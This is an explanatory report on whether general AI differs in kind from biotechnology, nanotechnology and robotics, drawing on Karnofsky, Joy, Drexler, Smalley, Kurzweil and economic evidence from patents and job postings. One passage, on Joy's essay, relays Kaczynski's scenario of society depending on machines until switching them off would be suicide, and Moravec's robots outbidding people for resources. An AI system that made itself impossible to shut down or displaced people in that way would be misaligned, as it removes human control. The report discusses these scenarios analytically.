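# Is general AI a different kind of transformative technology from biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics?

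## The technologies compared and what a difference in kind would mean

General AI is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that could do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. For decades, writers on the long-term future have discussed it alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics as one of a few technologies that might remake society. Some count it as one more member of that group, while others liken it to electricity or to a new technique for making inventions. Still others think it has no real precedent, because it could reason, plan and act for itself.

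Part of the disagreement is about words. "Nanotechnology" covers both water filters and machines that nobody has built. "Transformative" can mean bringing as much change as electricity did, or as much as the whole industrial revolution did. And people who call AI "different in kind" may be making any of three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

### The four technologies

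Gubrud (1997) gave an early definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for general AI) in the paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant a system that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military work, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He did not require the system to be conscious or resemble a brain.

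Later definitions vary. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, collects several in its short guide *AGI*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels and places ChatGPT and Gemini at the "Emerging" level. METR's own working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. Superintelligence, which goes beyond general AI, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

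Biotechnology uses living things, or parts of them, to make products or gain knowledge. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, provides the standard definition, which Eurostat's *Glossary:Biotechnology* (2021) reproduces. It defines biotechnology as science and technology applied to organisms and to their "parts, products and models". This is broad enough to include many traditional activities, as P-BIO's *What is Biotechnology?* points out, so the OECD adds a list of modern techniques, including gene editing. With gene editing, a laboratory can change a chosen stretch of a plant's DNA, and the plant passes the change on through its seeds.

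Nanotechnology has two largely unrelated meanings. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* gives the official American one, which is the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can become stronger, change colour or react more readily. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, according to the Initiative. A typical product is a cheap filter for drinking water.

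Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things by using machines to place molecules precisely. Its central device is the assembler, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined as a molecular machine that could build a very wide range of structures, including copies of itself. Gubrud supposed that mature assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, so a country could turn its available raw materials into finished weapons in about a day. He also wrote, in 1997, that no one was close to making an assembler. Supporters of the proposal dislike the official definition of nanotechnology, which is based on size. The Foresight Institute's *A better nanotechnology definition* complains that the American programme adopted it after giving up on a more useful one. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) instead defines the field as precise control of the structure of matter and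 divides it into four levels. Sales of nanoscale coatings and filters are not evidence for or against assemblers.

Robotics is the building of machines that sense, move and do physical work. A familiar example is the robot arm that welds car bodies. Carmakers accounted for 13,500 of the 38,000 industrial robots installed in the United States in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The federation's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) puts the worldwide stock at a record 5 million. Robotics is harder to separate from AI than biotechnology and nanotechnology are, because an AI program can control a robot. METR still separates the two, and treats robots that could do nearly all physical work as a further development that might follow general AI.

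### How large a change counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky, then choosing causes for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a term for powerful AI that did not depend on its resembling a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. He then gave three more detailed conditions, any one of which would do:

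- AI could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- AI could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages in 2016.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

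Transformative AI need not be general. A system that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might be transformative if it sped up science enough. General AI could also, in principle, fail to be transformative if law or cost kept it out of most workplaces.

Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who met the definition underestimated how much change it requires, taking it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business writing. To correct this, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes left by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

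In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish levels of transformative change. All involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in breadth (how many areas of life change) and extremity (how much they change).

Nuclear weapons are their model for *narrowly transformative* change. The bomb permanently changed how great powers think about war, but its effects stayed within a few domains. Electricity is simply *transformative*. It reached nearly every part of life, and removing it now would probably kill a great many people by disrupting health care and trade. Yet it did not change the trend in long-run measures of human progress as the industrial revolution did. On a chart of world output and war-making capacity since 2000 BCE, that change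 is clear even on a logarithmic scale, which compresses large increases. They call change of this size *radically transformative*, and only this top level matches what Karnofsky meant. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be "transformative" while expecting very different amounts of change.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that the top level is awkward, because the industrial revolution was not a technology. Steam, coal, factories, railways and social conditions all contributed to it, and historians do not agree that any single invention has ever caused change on that scale. They answer that AI is arguably unique in being an underlying method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning.

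Being a cluster of technologies is a weak ground for calling general AI unique, because most fields are clusters if the label is broad enough. *OECD Biotechnology Statistics 2006* describes biotechnology as a group of related biotechnologies, and the US National Academies say that nanotechnology "is not one type of technology with a defined use".

### Three claims inside "different in kind"

The first two claims are about AI itself, and the third is about preparing for it. The *property claim* is that AI has some feature that no other technology does, such as the ability to reason about an unfamiliar problem. The *magnitude claim* is that AI's effects would be larger or faster than those of any earlier technology. The *precedent claim* is that past technologies are a poor guide to forecasting AI or making policy for it.

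Ordinary nanotechnology shows that a technology can have a unique property without having unusually large effects. Its official definition rests on "unique phenomena" at the nanoscale, so the property claim is true of it almost by definition. The National Nanotechnology Initiative lists results such as water filters, lighter materials, better-targeted drugs and smaller electronics. These are useful, but few people would rank them with the industrial revolution, and a forecaster who had treated them as ordinary new materials and devices would have been mostly right.

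General AI could turn out the same way. Suppose a system can plan and manage a year-long engineering project, which no steam engine or edited gene can do. But drug trials still take years, power stations still need building, and firms reorganise around the system about as slowly as factories did around the electric motor. Output would then grow roughly as it did under electrification. The property claim would be true, but the magnitude claim would be false, and so would the precedent claim, because someone who had studied electrification would have made a good forecast.

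The magnitude claim does not depend on the precedent claim either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds the magnitude claim as strongly as almost anyone, expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s, in an event he calls the Singularity. He reaches this view by extrapolating from history, which he considers an excellent guide. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe his "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, while the succession of technologies keeps rising exponentially. Nuclear weapons are close to the opposite case, because they made earlier wars a poor guide to strategy but left most of economic life much as it was.

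Of the three claims, only the precedent claim has practical consequences. A regulator who learns that AI has a novel property still needs to know whether the rules that worked for drugs or aircraft will work for AI. The answer may also differ by subject. For example, past technologies could be a fair guide to how fast firms adopt AI but a poor guide to whether governments can contain it.

It is also the hardest claim to test. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will be transformative rest less on technical facts than on views of history: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how much of the past forecasters should use, and whether new ideas will outpace the obstacles to further progress. One of their cases shows how easily past patterns can mislead. In 2005 Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected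 it to level off at about 72% of people. In the United States it is now about 92%. Modis had called his figure notional, and few people think the internet was wholly without precedent. A missed forecast about AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI is different in kind.

Still, Fisher and Severini's conclusion applies better to century-long forecasts than to narrower questions. People can measure, for example, how long firms take to adopt a tool or how much laboratory time a new drug needs.

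### Seven criteria, and how they can settle the answer

To say where AI differs from the other technologies, one needs features on which to compare them. Seven recur in the literature:

- Breadth of use is the share of the economy and of daily life that a technology reaches. Electricity has it and nuclear weapons do not.
- Effect on other invention is how far the technology speeds up discovery elsewhere. Karnofsky thought that unexpectedly strong progress in AI might bring unexpectedly fast progress in biology, energy and manufacturing, possibly in several of them at once.
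- Self-amplification is the capacity of a technology to help produce more of itself, or better versions. Assemblers would build assemblers, and AI systems might do AI research.
- Autonomy is how far a system chooses its own steps towards a goal. An arm that repeats one weld has almost none.
- Dependence on physical work is how much progress must wait for experiments, materials and construction.
- Speed of diffusion is how quickly the technology spreads once someone has invented it. Gubrud noted that a factory can copy a trained machine without giving each copy a twenty-year education, though only as fast as it can make the hardware.
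- Ease of containment is how well owners and governments can keep the technology where they want it. Gubrud thought that inspectors could detect a mass build-up of assembler-made weapons, provided that states let them in.

The answer can change depending on which of these tests are used. AI is similar to biotechnology and nanotechnology in breadth. The OECD's *Revised proposal for the revision of the statistical definitions of biotechnology* calls both "enabling technologies" with applications in many industries. If the test is whether a thing physically copies itself, bacteria and assemblers belong together and a computer program does not belong with them. If the test is autonomy, few other technologies resemble general AI.

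The definition of AGI can also settle the question. Gubrud defines AGI as able to replace a human mind in almost any industrial task, which already implies breadth and considerable autonomy. METR also records definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or growth of 10% a year in world output. Under the growth definition, an AGI with modest economic effects is impossible, so the magnitude claim is true by definition, regardless of the evidence.

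Adding up scores across all seven criteria would not help much, because the criteria overlap. Gubrud observes that a fully automated production system is potentially self-replicating, even if it copies itself far more slowly than an assembler would. Factories and mines with enough autonomy would therefore also be self-amplifying, and a tally would count one underlying ability twice, as autonomy and as self-amplification. It makes more sense to ask whether each difference would change a forecast or a policy.

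### Fair and unfair pairings

The most common mistake in these comparisons is to compare an imagined general AI with today's biotechnology. Real biotechnology has failed trials, high costs and regulators, while an imagined technology has none of these because nobody has yet tried to build, sell or insure it. The imagined AI will therefore look more powerful on nearly every criterion, largely because it is imagined. People make the reverse mistake when they compare a present-day chatbot with hypothetical self-replicating assemblers and conclude that AI is less powerful.

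A fair comparison matches current forms with current forms and mature forms with mature forms.

| Technology | Current form | Mature form |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The systems of 2025 and 2026 | General AI |
| Biotechnology | Gene editing, DNA sequencing | A dramatically better ability to understand and modify the human body and brain (Karnofsky) |
| Nanotechnology | Nanoscale filters, materials and drugs | Self-replicating assemblers (Gubrud) |
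| Robotics | Industrial arms and professional service robots | Robots able to do virtually all physical tasks (METR) |

The technologies in the right-hand column are not equally likely to be developed, and assemblers may prove unworkable. The pairing only prevents us from comparing one technology's future form with another's present form.

Gubrud's paper passes this test, since both of his technologies are imaginary and fully developed. He argues that advanced AI alone could lead to essentially the same military dilemmas as assemblers, because it too would let a state produce weapons without waiting for human labour. This does not support the view that AI is unique. He expected the two together to bring much greater speed.

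In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% chance or less of competing with ordinary meat in the same period. Both forecasts reasonably start from the state of the field at the time. His reason for the difference was that one could name several hard steps in the life sciences, with delays for slow experiments and regulatory approval, but no such clear obstacles for AI. That may reflect a real difference between the fields, but it may also reflect how far each had progressed, since obstacles are easier to list once people have tried to overcome them. Karnofsky limited the point to AI's position "at this time", so it is evidence about the state of the field in 2016 and only weak evidence about what kind of technology AI is.

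Pairing technologies at different stages of maturity can be useful if the writer states the mismatch, since the technologies may not mature together. For example, a writer could reasonably ask what general AI would do for a biotechnology that still depended on today's laboratories. The answer would describe how one technology affects the other, but it could not be used to rank them.

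## The view that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology belong to one family

People who put AI in one family with biotechnology and nanotechnology usually think the whole family is extraordinary. They see a sharp break between the technologies of the twentieth century and those of the twenty-first, and they regard AI as only one of several new technologies that differ from what came before. Some writers group these technologies because each would help to build the others, and some because they expect all of them to be dangerous in the same way.

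### Assemblers and automated engineers

The idea that these technologies would build one another comes mainly from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced molecular nanotechnology to a wide audience. The book describes an assembler, a molecular-scale machine with an arm, a supply of reactive molecules and a tiny computer. The computer follows stored instructions to steer the arm, which presses molecules one at a time against the workpiece where a chemical bond should form.

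To copy itself, an assembler would run the instructions for building an assembler. It would make a second arm and a second computer from the molecules around it, then copy the instructions into the new machine, which could then copy itself. Living cells already do something similar. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, links small molecules in the order set by a genetic message, and some of the proteins it makes go into new ribosomes. Drexler took this as evidence that molecular machines can build molecular machines.

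*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists what Drexler expected from molecular assemblers: perfectly precise manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the settlement of the solar system. In a chapter on dangers in his book, Drexler also named replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

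Readers often took Drexler's claims to be even larger than they were. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, notes that the phrase "universal assembler" appears only in a section heading of Drexler's book, and that he wrote in the text that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. His later technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), covers fewer starting materials and fewer uses. He also held it to a stricter standard of proof, according to Open Philanthropy's published notes (2015) of a conversation with him.

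AI comes into *Engines of Creation* because assemblers create a design problem. A machine that can place every molecule in a product needs a plan for every molecule, and human engineers could not draw up such plans by hand. Drexler expected automated design to supply them, and he distinguished two kinds of AI. *Technical AI* deals with the physical world by designing parts, working out how they would behave and improving them. *Social AI* deals with people, so it has to understand language and hold a conversation. A program could be a superb engineer without these social abilities, and Drexler thought that technical AI would be the kind to speed up technology.

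Technical AI would then design better assemblers, and assemblers would build much faster computers for technical AI to run on. This feedback is the best reason for treating the two technologies as a family, because it predicts that progress in one should lead to progress in the other. But it does not require general AI, since Drexler's technical AI is narrower than that. The systems of 2025 and 2026 have also developed in nearly the opposite order to the one he stressed, with language models able to chat fluently before they could do much engineering.

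### Joy's argument from self-replication

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that these technologies belong together because of the danger they pose. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) groups genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR and argues that they threaten people in a way that earlier technologies did not.

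Joy's argument starts from self-replication. A single replicating device can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In genetics he feared an engineered plague, released by accident or on purpose. In nanotechnology he feared "gray goo", its enthusiasts' name for a mass of replicators that spread like pollen and consume the living world. Drexler had himself described artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. In robotics Joy feared a new species of intelligent machine that would displace humans.

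Joy expected small groups and even individuals to become capable of causing such a disaster, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". To build a nuclear weapon, a state had needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to be large. Joy thought that GNR would need neither rare materials nor large plants, so knowledge alone would be enough.

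Joy then asked who would be able to stop them. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and other countries could detect a test by its radioactivity. Companies, however, were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, and the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Inspectors would therefore have to enter ordinary businesses and examine their data, which the businesses would resist.

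Joy was not reassured by defences either. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a shield could go wrong and attack the biosphere, as a person's immune system can attack the body. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, his term for giving up some lines of research altogether. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. The country had reasoned that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so it would be safer if nobody had done the work.

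Joy made what the previous section calls a precedent claim about the whole family. He thought nuclear arms control was a poor guide to anything that copies itself and needs only knowledge. The claim is strongest for genetics, where self-replicating organisms already exist. He grouped a mature form of nanotechnology that nobody had built with a form of biotechnology that farmers were already planting.

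### How AI gets onto Joy's list

Joy includes AI under robotics, as the mind of an intelligent robot, rather than giving it its own initial. He thought computers would be powerful enough for such a robot by about 2030, and that once one existed it would be "only a small step" to robots that made improved copies of themselves. He based the date on a friend's report that molecular electronics, a form of nanotechnology in which single molecules replace etched transistors, had become practical. He concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as those of 2000. Joy, like Drexler, therefore thought one technology in the family would help advance another.

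The robot body is important to Joy's argument. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs can replicate out of control. He considered this a nuisance because at worst it disables a machine or brings down a network, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could do substantial damage in the physical world. By that standard, a general AI that ran only on servers would belong with computer viruses, not with these technologies. Most discussion of general AI today is about such systems. A modern defender of Joy would have to add that software can now do serious harm through the people, companies and machines connected to it. That is reasonable, but the harm would come from what the software can do, and copying would only increase it.

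The claim about small groups also applies poorly to robots. Unlike a bacterium, which needs little more than food to divide, a robot that copied itself would need motors, sensors and chips, which come from large factories with long supply chains. To do this without help, it would have to run most of an industrial economy, which a lone individual with some dangerous knowledge could hardly arrange.

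Other passages in the essay give a separate reason to fear intelligent machines. Joy's unease began when he met Kurzweil and heard him argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil's book troubled him most where it quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In the quoted passage, people hand over decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until human beings could not afford to live. Kaczynski's scenario doesn't require machines to copy themselves, and in Moravec's, people lose out because robots are better competitors. Neither danger has a counterpart in gene-edited crops or molecular factories. Joy's essay, the best-known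 argument for grouping these technologies, therefore also contains a fair part of the argument for treating AI separately.

### Overlapping revolutions and converging technologies

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy's worries, used the same three initials in 2005 but was far more hopeful. His article *Reinventing humanity* describes overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics that would fill the first half of the twenty-first century. He saw information as common to all three. Genetics applies it to living things and nanotechnology to matter in general. By robotics he mainly meant "strong AI", his term for machine intelligence at or above the human level.

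Kurzweil expected strong AI to be the most powerful of the three, because intelligence can find ways round the limits on everything else, including the other two. His position is therefore closer than the shared initials suggest to the view that AI is different in kind. He grouped the three together because he saw a common pace of progress. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, roughly a thousand times what the twentieth century achieved. He expected the first 20 years' worth by 2014, but nobody can check whether it arrived because there is no agreed way to measure progress across all technology.

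American officials had meanwhile built a programme around a larger group of technologies. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. It brought together nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, often shortened to NBIC. The editors observed that genes, nerve cells and computer chips all have working parts at the nanoscale. They reasoned that scientists who could measure and control matter at that scale should be able to combine their fields, for instance in an implant that links a nerve to a computer.

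For the physical technologies, this is a better basis for a family than shared danger. Laboratory work supported it within a few years. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of American nanotechnology policy, describes researchers who took a protein motor from living cells, built it into tiny mechanical devices, and used zinc to stop and restart it. It is hard to say whether that is biotechnology or nanotechnology, because both work at the nanoscale, and the Council remarked that the line between them was blurring. AI has a weaker claim to belong, because the nanoscale explains very little about how an AI system reasons. A program runs on nanoscale transistors, but its designers rarely need to think about them, and the same program can run on quite different chips.

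### Whether assemblers are possible

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but Richard Smalley thought it would never come. Smalley had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering the cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, and *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into nanotechnology. In 2003 he and Drexler debated the question in four letters, published in a chemists' magazine with an introduction by Baum.

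Smalley originally objected that a machine must control several atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around them. The fingers would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to one might not come off. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. An assembler would bring one reactive molecule up to another, and the atoms within each molecule would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He said that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry this way without fingers.

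Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he noted that they work in water. An assembler that relied on them would need water inside it and a way to replace worn-out enzymes, and it could not make anything that is unstable in water. Biology builds an immense variety of things, he pointed out, but it cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler had an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley asked him to describe it, because such a chemistry had eluded chemists for centuries.

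Drexler replied that living things had inspired his proposal but that he did not plan to copy them. He envisioned a desktop factory in which conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, which would join them into small parts and then join small parts into larger ones. The molecules would meet only where the machinery brought them together, instead of colliding at random in a liquid as in ordinary chemistry, and this would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists could already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, he added, and precise positioning would let them arrange such materials into complicated products.

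In the last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and guiding them takes a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms, which is more or less what an enzyme is. He conceded that simple positioning might work for some reactions, but said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of such reactions was anything but "very, very short".

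The fingers objection fails because it was aimed at a machine that Drexler had not proposed. The objection that controlled synthesis needs water is doubtful. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse this claim. That is Drexler's own account, published by an institute he founded, but the National Research Council later gave examples that support him. It noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in watery surroundings, and that some enzymes work at temperatures and pressures outside the normal range for life.

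Smalley's point about the short list was much better. Drexler had calculations to counter it but no experiments. The New Atlantis (2004) said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him since *Nanosystems* appeared. That may well have been true, but a design can go unrefuted for a long time when nobody tries to build it.

### What the 2006 review found

The National Research Council committee found that molecules could manufacture useful things by self-assembly, settling into a stable pattern unaided, as water does when it freezes. It also found that industry already used the process to make membranes and simple medical sensors. Complicated products are harder to make this way because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, and the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a product with a thousand joints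 will nearly always work, but one with a billion will contain about a thousand faults. Cells and chip factories deal with this problem by checking and sorting as they go.

The committee also reviewed how precisely researchers could already place atoms. They had covered a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen and used an extremely sharp metal tip to knock off chosen atoms, leaving gaps where further reactions could occur. In 2004 a team in Australia used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning materials at this scale, but it saw a "vast gulf" between such slow experiments and a working factory. It estimated that industry would reach the scale of atoms in about forty years, around 2046, if the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years.

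Factories of the kind Drexler described would have to meet harder conditions. To make large objects cheaply, they would have to combine very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. The committee called the theoretical work on them "visionary engineering analysis". Foresight Institute's *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's conclusion that the reliability of such systems was very hard to predict, that experiments to support a prediction did not appear to exist, and that it would be appropriate to carry some out. The institute, which promotes the field, presented this as encouragement, but the committee was also admitting that the central idea had not been tested experimentally twenty years after *Engines of Creation*.

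### Factories without free replicators

By then Drexler had also given up the image Joy had relied on. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. According to Drexler's summary in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), the paper showed that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing, his later name for molecular nanotechnology. The desktop factory could not move about or feed on whatever it found outside, and somebody would have to supply it with prepared chemicals. A free-living replicator would be difficult to build and of little use. Drexler and Phoenix did not call it impossible, however, and they wanted governments to ban it.

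This does not remove self-replication entirely. Drexler wrote in his 2003 letter that the products of a nanofactory would include more nanofactories, so their number could still grow very quickly. But each one would need materials and an order to build, as a machine tool does when a workshop uses it to make another, so the growth would stop if people stopped supplying materials.

If Drexler and Phoenix are right, nanotechnology does not share the danger that Joy thought it shared with genetics, because a nanofactory could not escape and spread on its own as an engineered virus can. The remaining danger is that governments would use such factories to make weapons very quickly, and Drexler and Phoenix thought military competition deserved more attention than grey goo. An arms race between states is a different problem from an accident in a small laboratory, and is much more like the nuclear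 age, which Joy had contrasted with his three technologies.

### Molecular nanotechnology in 2026

The twenty years in Joy's forecast ended in 2020, and as of October 2026 no laboratory has publicly demonstrated an assembler or a nanofactory. Molecular electronics, which he expected to become enormously lucrative before 2010, has not replaced etched silicon chips. AI has advanced a long way on those chips, without the help Joy expected from nanotechnology.

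Some of the research that Drexler hoped would lead to assemblers has succeeded in its own right. Australian physicists progressed from placing single phosphorus atoms to building small experimental quantum processors, using the same general method to place the atoms. Biochemists learned to design proteins that do not occur in nature, and David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. The other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a fair example of what Drexler meant by technical AI, since it works on a physical problem and does not need to hold conversations. So far, such AI has mostly helped research in biology.

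Of the technologies on Joy's list, only engineered organisms now replicate themselves in the way that concerned him. Assemblers do not exist, and no industrial robot now in use can build another without people and a supply chain. AI programs are easy to copy, but Joy dismissed that kind of replication as a nuisance. He grouped the technologies into a family based on the forms he expected them to take. That family may yet turn out to be real, but the record since 2000 gives little support to the idea that its members would advance together.

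### Shared danger and shared nature

Even if assemblers do work one day and all three technologies prove as dangerous as Joy feared, they could still be quite unlike one another. People have long grouped nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together because each can kill on a vast scale, yet a virus, a nerve gas and a lump of plutonium have almost nothing else in common. Similarly, an engineered virus would do harm by multiplying inside bodies, while Moravec's robots would do it by outbidding people for land and energy. Studying one would not help anybody forecast the other, which is the main objection to the family view.

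A defender of the view can accept all of that and reply that governments and scientists have different needs. A government has to know whether an accident could be undone, how many people could cause one, and whether inspectors could tell dangerous work from harmless work. If the answers are the same for engineered viruses and general AI, the same policy might suit both, even if the underlying science has little in common. Joy reasoned this way when he used the abandonment of biological weapons as a model for robotics and nanotechnology.

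The reply is right about priorities, but experience with older weapons suggests that it is less helpful on methods. States wanted to limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but they agreed separate conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, and they monitored nuclear tests by measuring radioactivity, which germs and nerve gas do not give off. Governments could likewise have good reason to worry about AI and engineered viruses together and still have to work out separately what inspectors should look for in each.

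## The view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity

Economists tend to group technologies by how they spread and what inventions they lead to, rather than by how dangerous they are. They call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Their standard examples are steam power, electricity and the computer. Many economists expect AI to become one too. If they are right, AI could change almost every kind of work and still follow a course similar to that of earlier general-purpose technologies.

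Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not necessarily set it apart from biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics, which economists have also proposed as general-purpose technologies. Whether the label distinguishes AI depends largely on how strict the tests for it are.

### The tests

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three tests in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Many industries must be able to use the technology, it must keep improving, and it must make invention more worthwhile in the industries that use it. Electricity easily meets all three. Cities first used it mainly for street lights and street railways, and factories and homes followed as engineers improved the supply. Manufacturers then invented washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators to run on it.

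The third test matters most because a technology that meets it creates a feedback loop. Cheaper power makes it worthwhile to design appliances. People who buy those appliances use more power, which makes it worthwhile to build better power stations. In *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis contrast this with an ordinary invention, which raises what an economy can produce once and then brings diminishing returns. The loop can stall if appliance makers wait for cheap power while power companies wait for customers, because both then invest too little.

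Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar proposed a stricter definition in *Economic Transformations* (2005). They look for a single recognisable technology that meets four conditions:

- It has a lot of room for improvement when it first appears.
- Much of the economy eventually uses it.
- It has many different uses.
- It has many spillovers, meaning effects on other technologies and on people who neither make nor buy it.

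The definition is stricter mainly because it distinguishes being widely used from having many uses. Light bulbs are in nearly every building, but they have few uses besides giving light.

They applied the definition to about 10,000 years of history and identified 24 technologies. Their 2005 list, the best-known list of general-purpose technologies, begins with the domestication of plants and includes writing, the steam engine, electricity, the computer and the internet. It also includes biotechnology and, as a forecast for some time in the twenty-first century, nanotechnology, but AI has no entry of its own.

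### Evidence from patents

Historians can judge electricity with a century of hindsight, but economists usually measure newer technologies through patents, because each patent cites the earlier ones it builds on. If a technology is general-purpose, later patents from many fields should cite its patents.

Economists often measure this with an index called generality. They find the share of later citations from each technical field, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from 1. If every citation comes from the same field, the score is 0. If the citations are spread evenly over five fields, it is 1 − 5 × (0.2)², or 0.8.

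In *An Empirical Test for General Purpose Technology* (2012), Maryann Feldman and Ji Woong Yoon used decades of patent citations to study recombinant DNA, the technique that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed in 1973 for splicing a gene into a piece of DNA that bacteria will then copy. They concluded that it had the features of a general-purpose technology. Drug companies used it to make human insulin in bacteria, and seed companies used it to change crops. But most of its uses are still in medicine, farming and chemicals, which suggests that a technology can influence inventors in many technical fields without reaching most of the economy.

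In *Assessing the Nature of Nanotechnology* (2008), Jan Youtie, Maurizio Iacopetta and Stuart Graham searched patent data for early signs of breadth, improvement and further invention. They found enough to treat nanotechnology as a possible emerging general-purpose technology. Their evidence concerns nanoscale materials and devices, because molecular assemblers did not exist.

### Evidence from job postings

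Patent citations take years to build up. Goldfarb and colleagues wanted a test that managers could use while a technology was still spreading, so they used job advertisements, which usually list the skills an employer wants. From about 202 million online postings in the United States between January 2010 and October 2019, they examined 22 much-discussed technologies, merged those that often appeared in the same advertisements, and compared the 16 that remained.

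They measured spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. A score of 0 means that demand for a skill is spread evenly across all industries, and a score near 1 means that a few industries have nearly all of it. They calculated one score for all jobs and another for research jobs alone. They use the research score as a proxy for the feedback loop, since researchers in many industries are presumably inventing things for many industries. The table gives their 2019 results for the technologies compared in this report.

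| Technology | Postings | Gini, all jobs | Research postings | Gini, research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 152,002 | 0.65 | 19,772 (13.0%) | 0.60 |
| Robotics | 105,108 | 0.57 | 6,405 (6.1%) | 0.64 |
| CRISPR gene editing | 3,670 | 0.95 | 2,609 (71.1%) | 0.90 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,081 | 0.90 | 441 (40.8%) | 0.94 |

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, had the most research jobs of the 16 technologies, and those jobs were the most widely spread. Cloud computing ranked second on spread and robotics a close third. When Goldfarb and colleagues counted all jobs, robotics was more widespread than machine learning. They judged machine learning relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology and did not rule out robotics.

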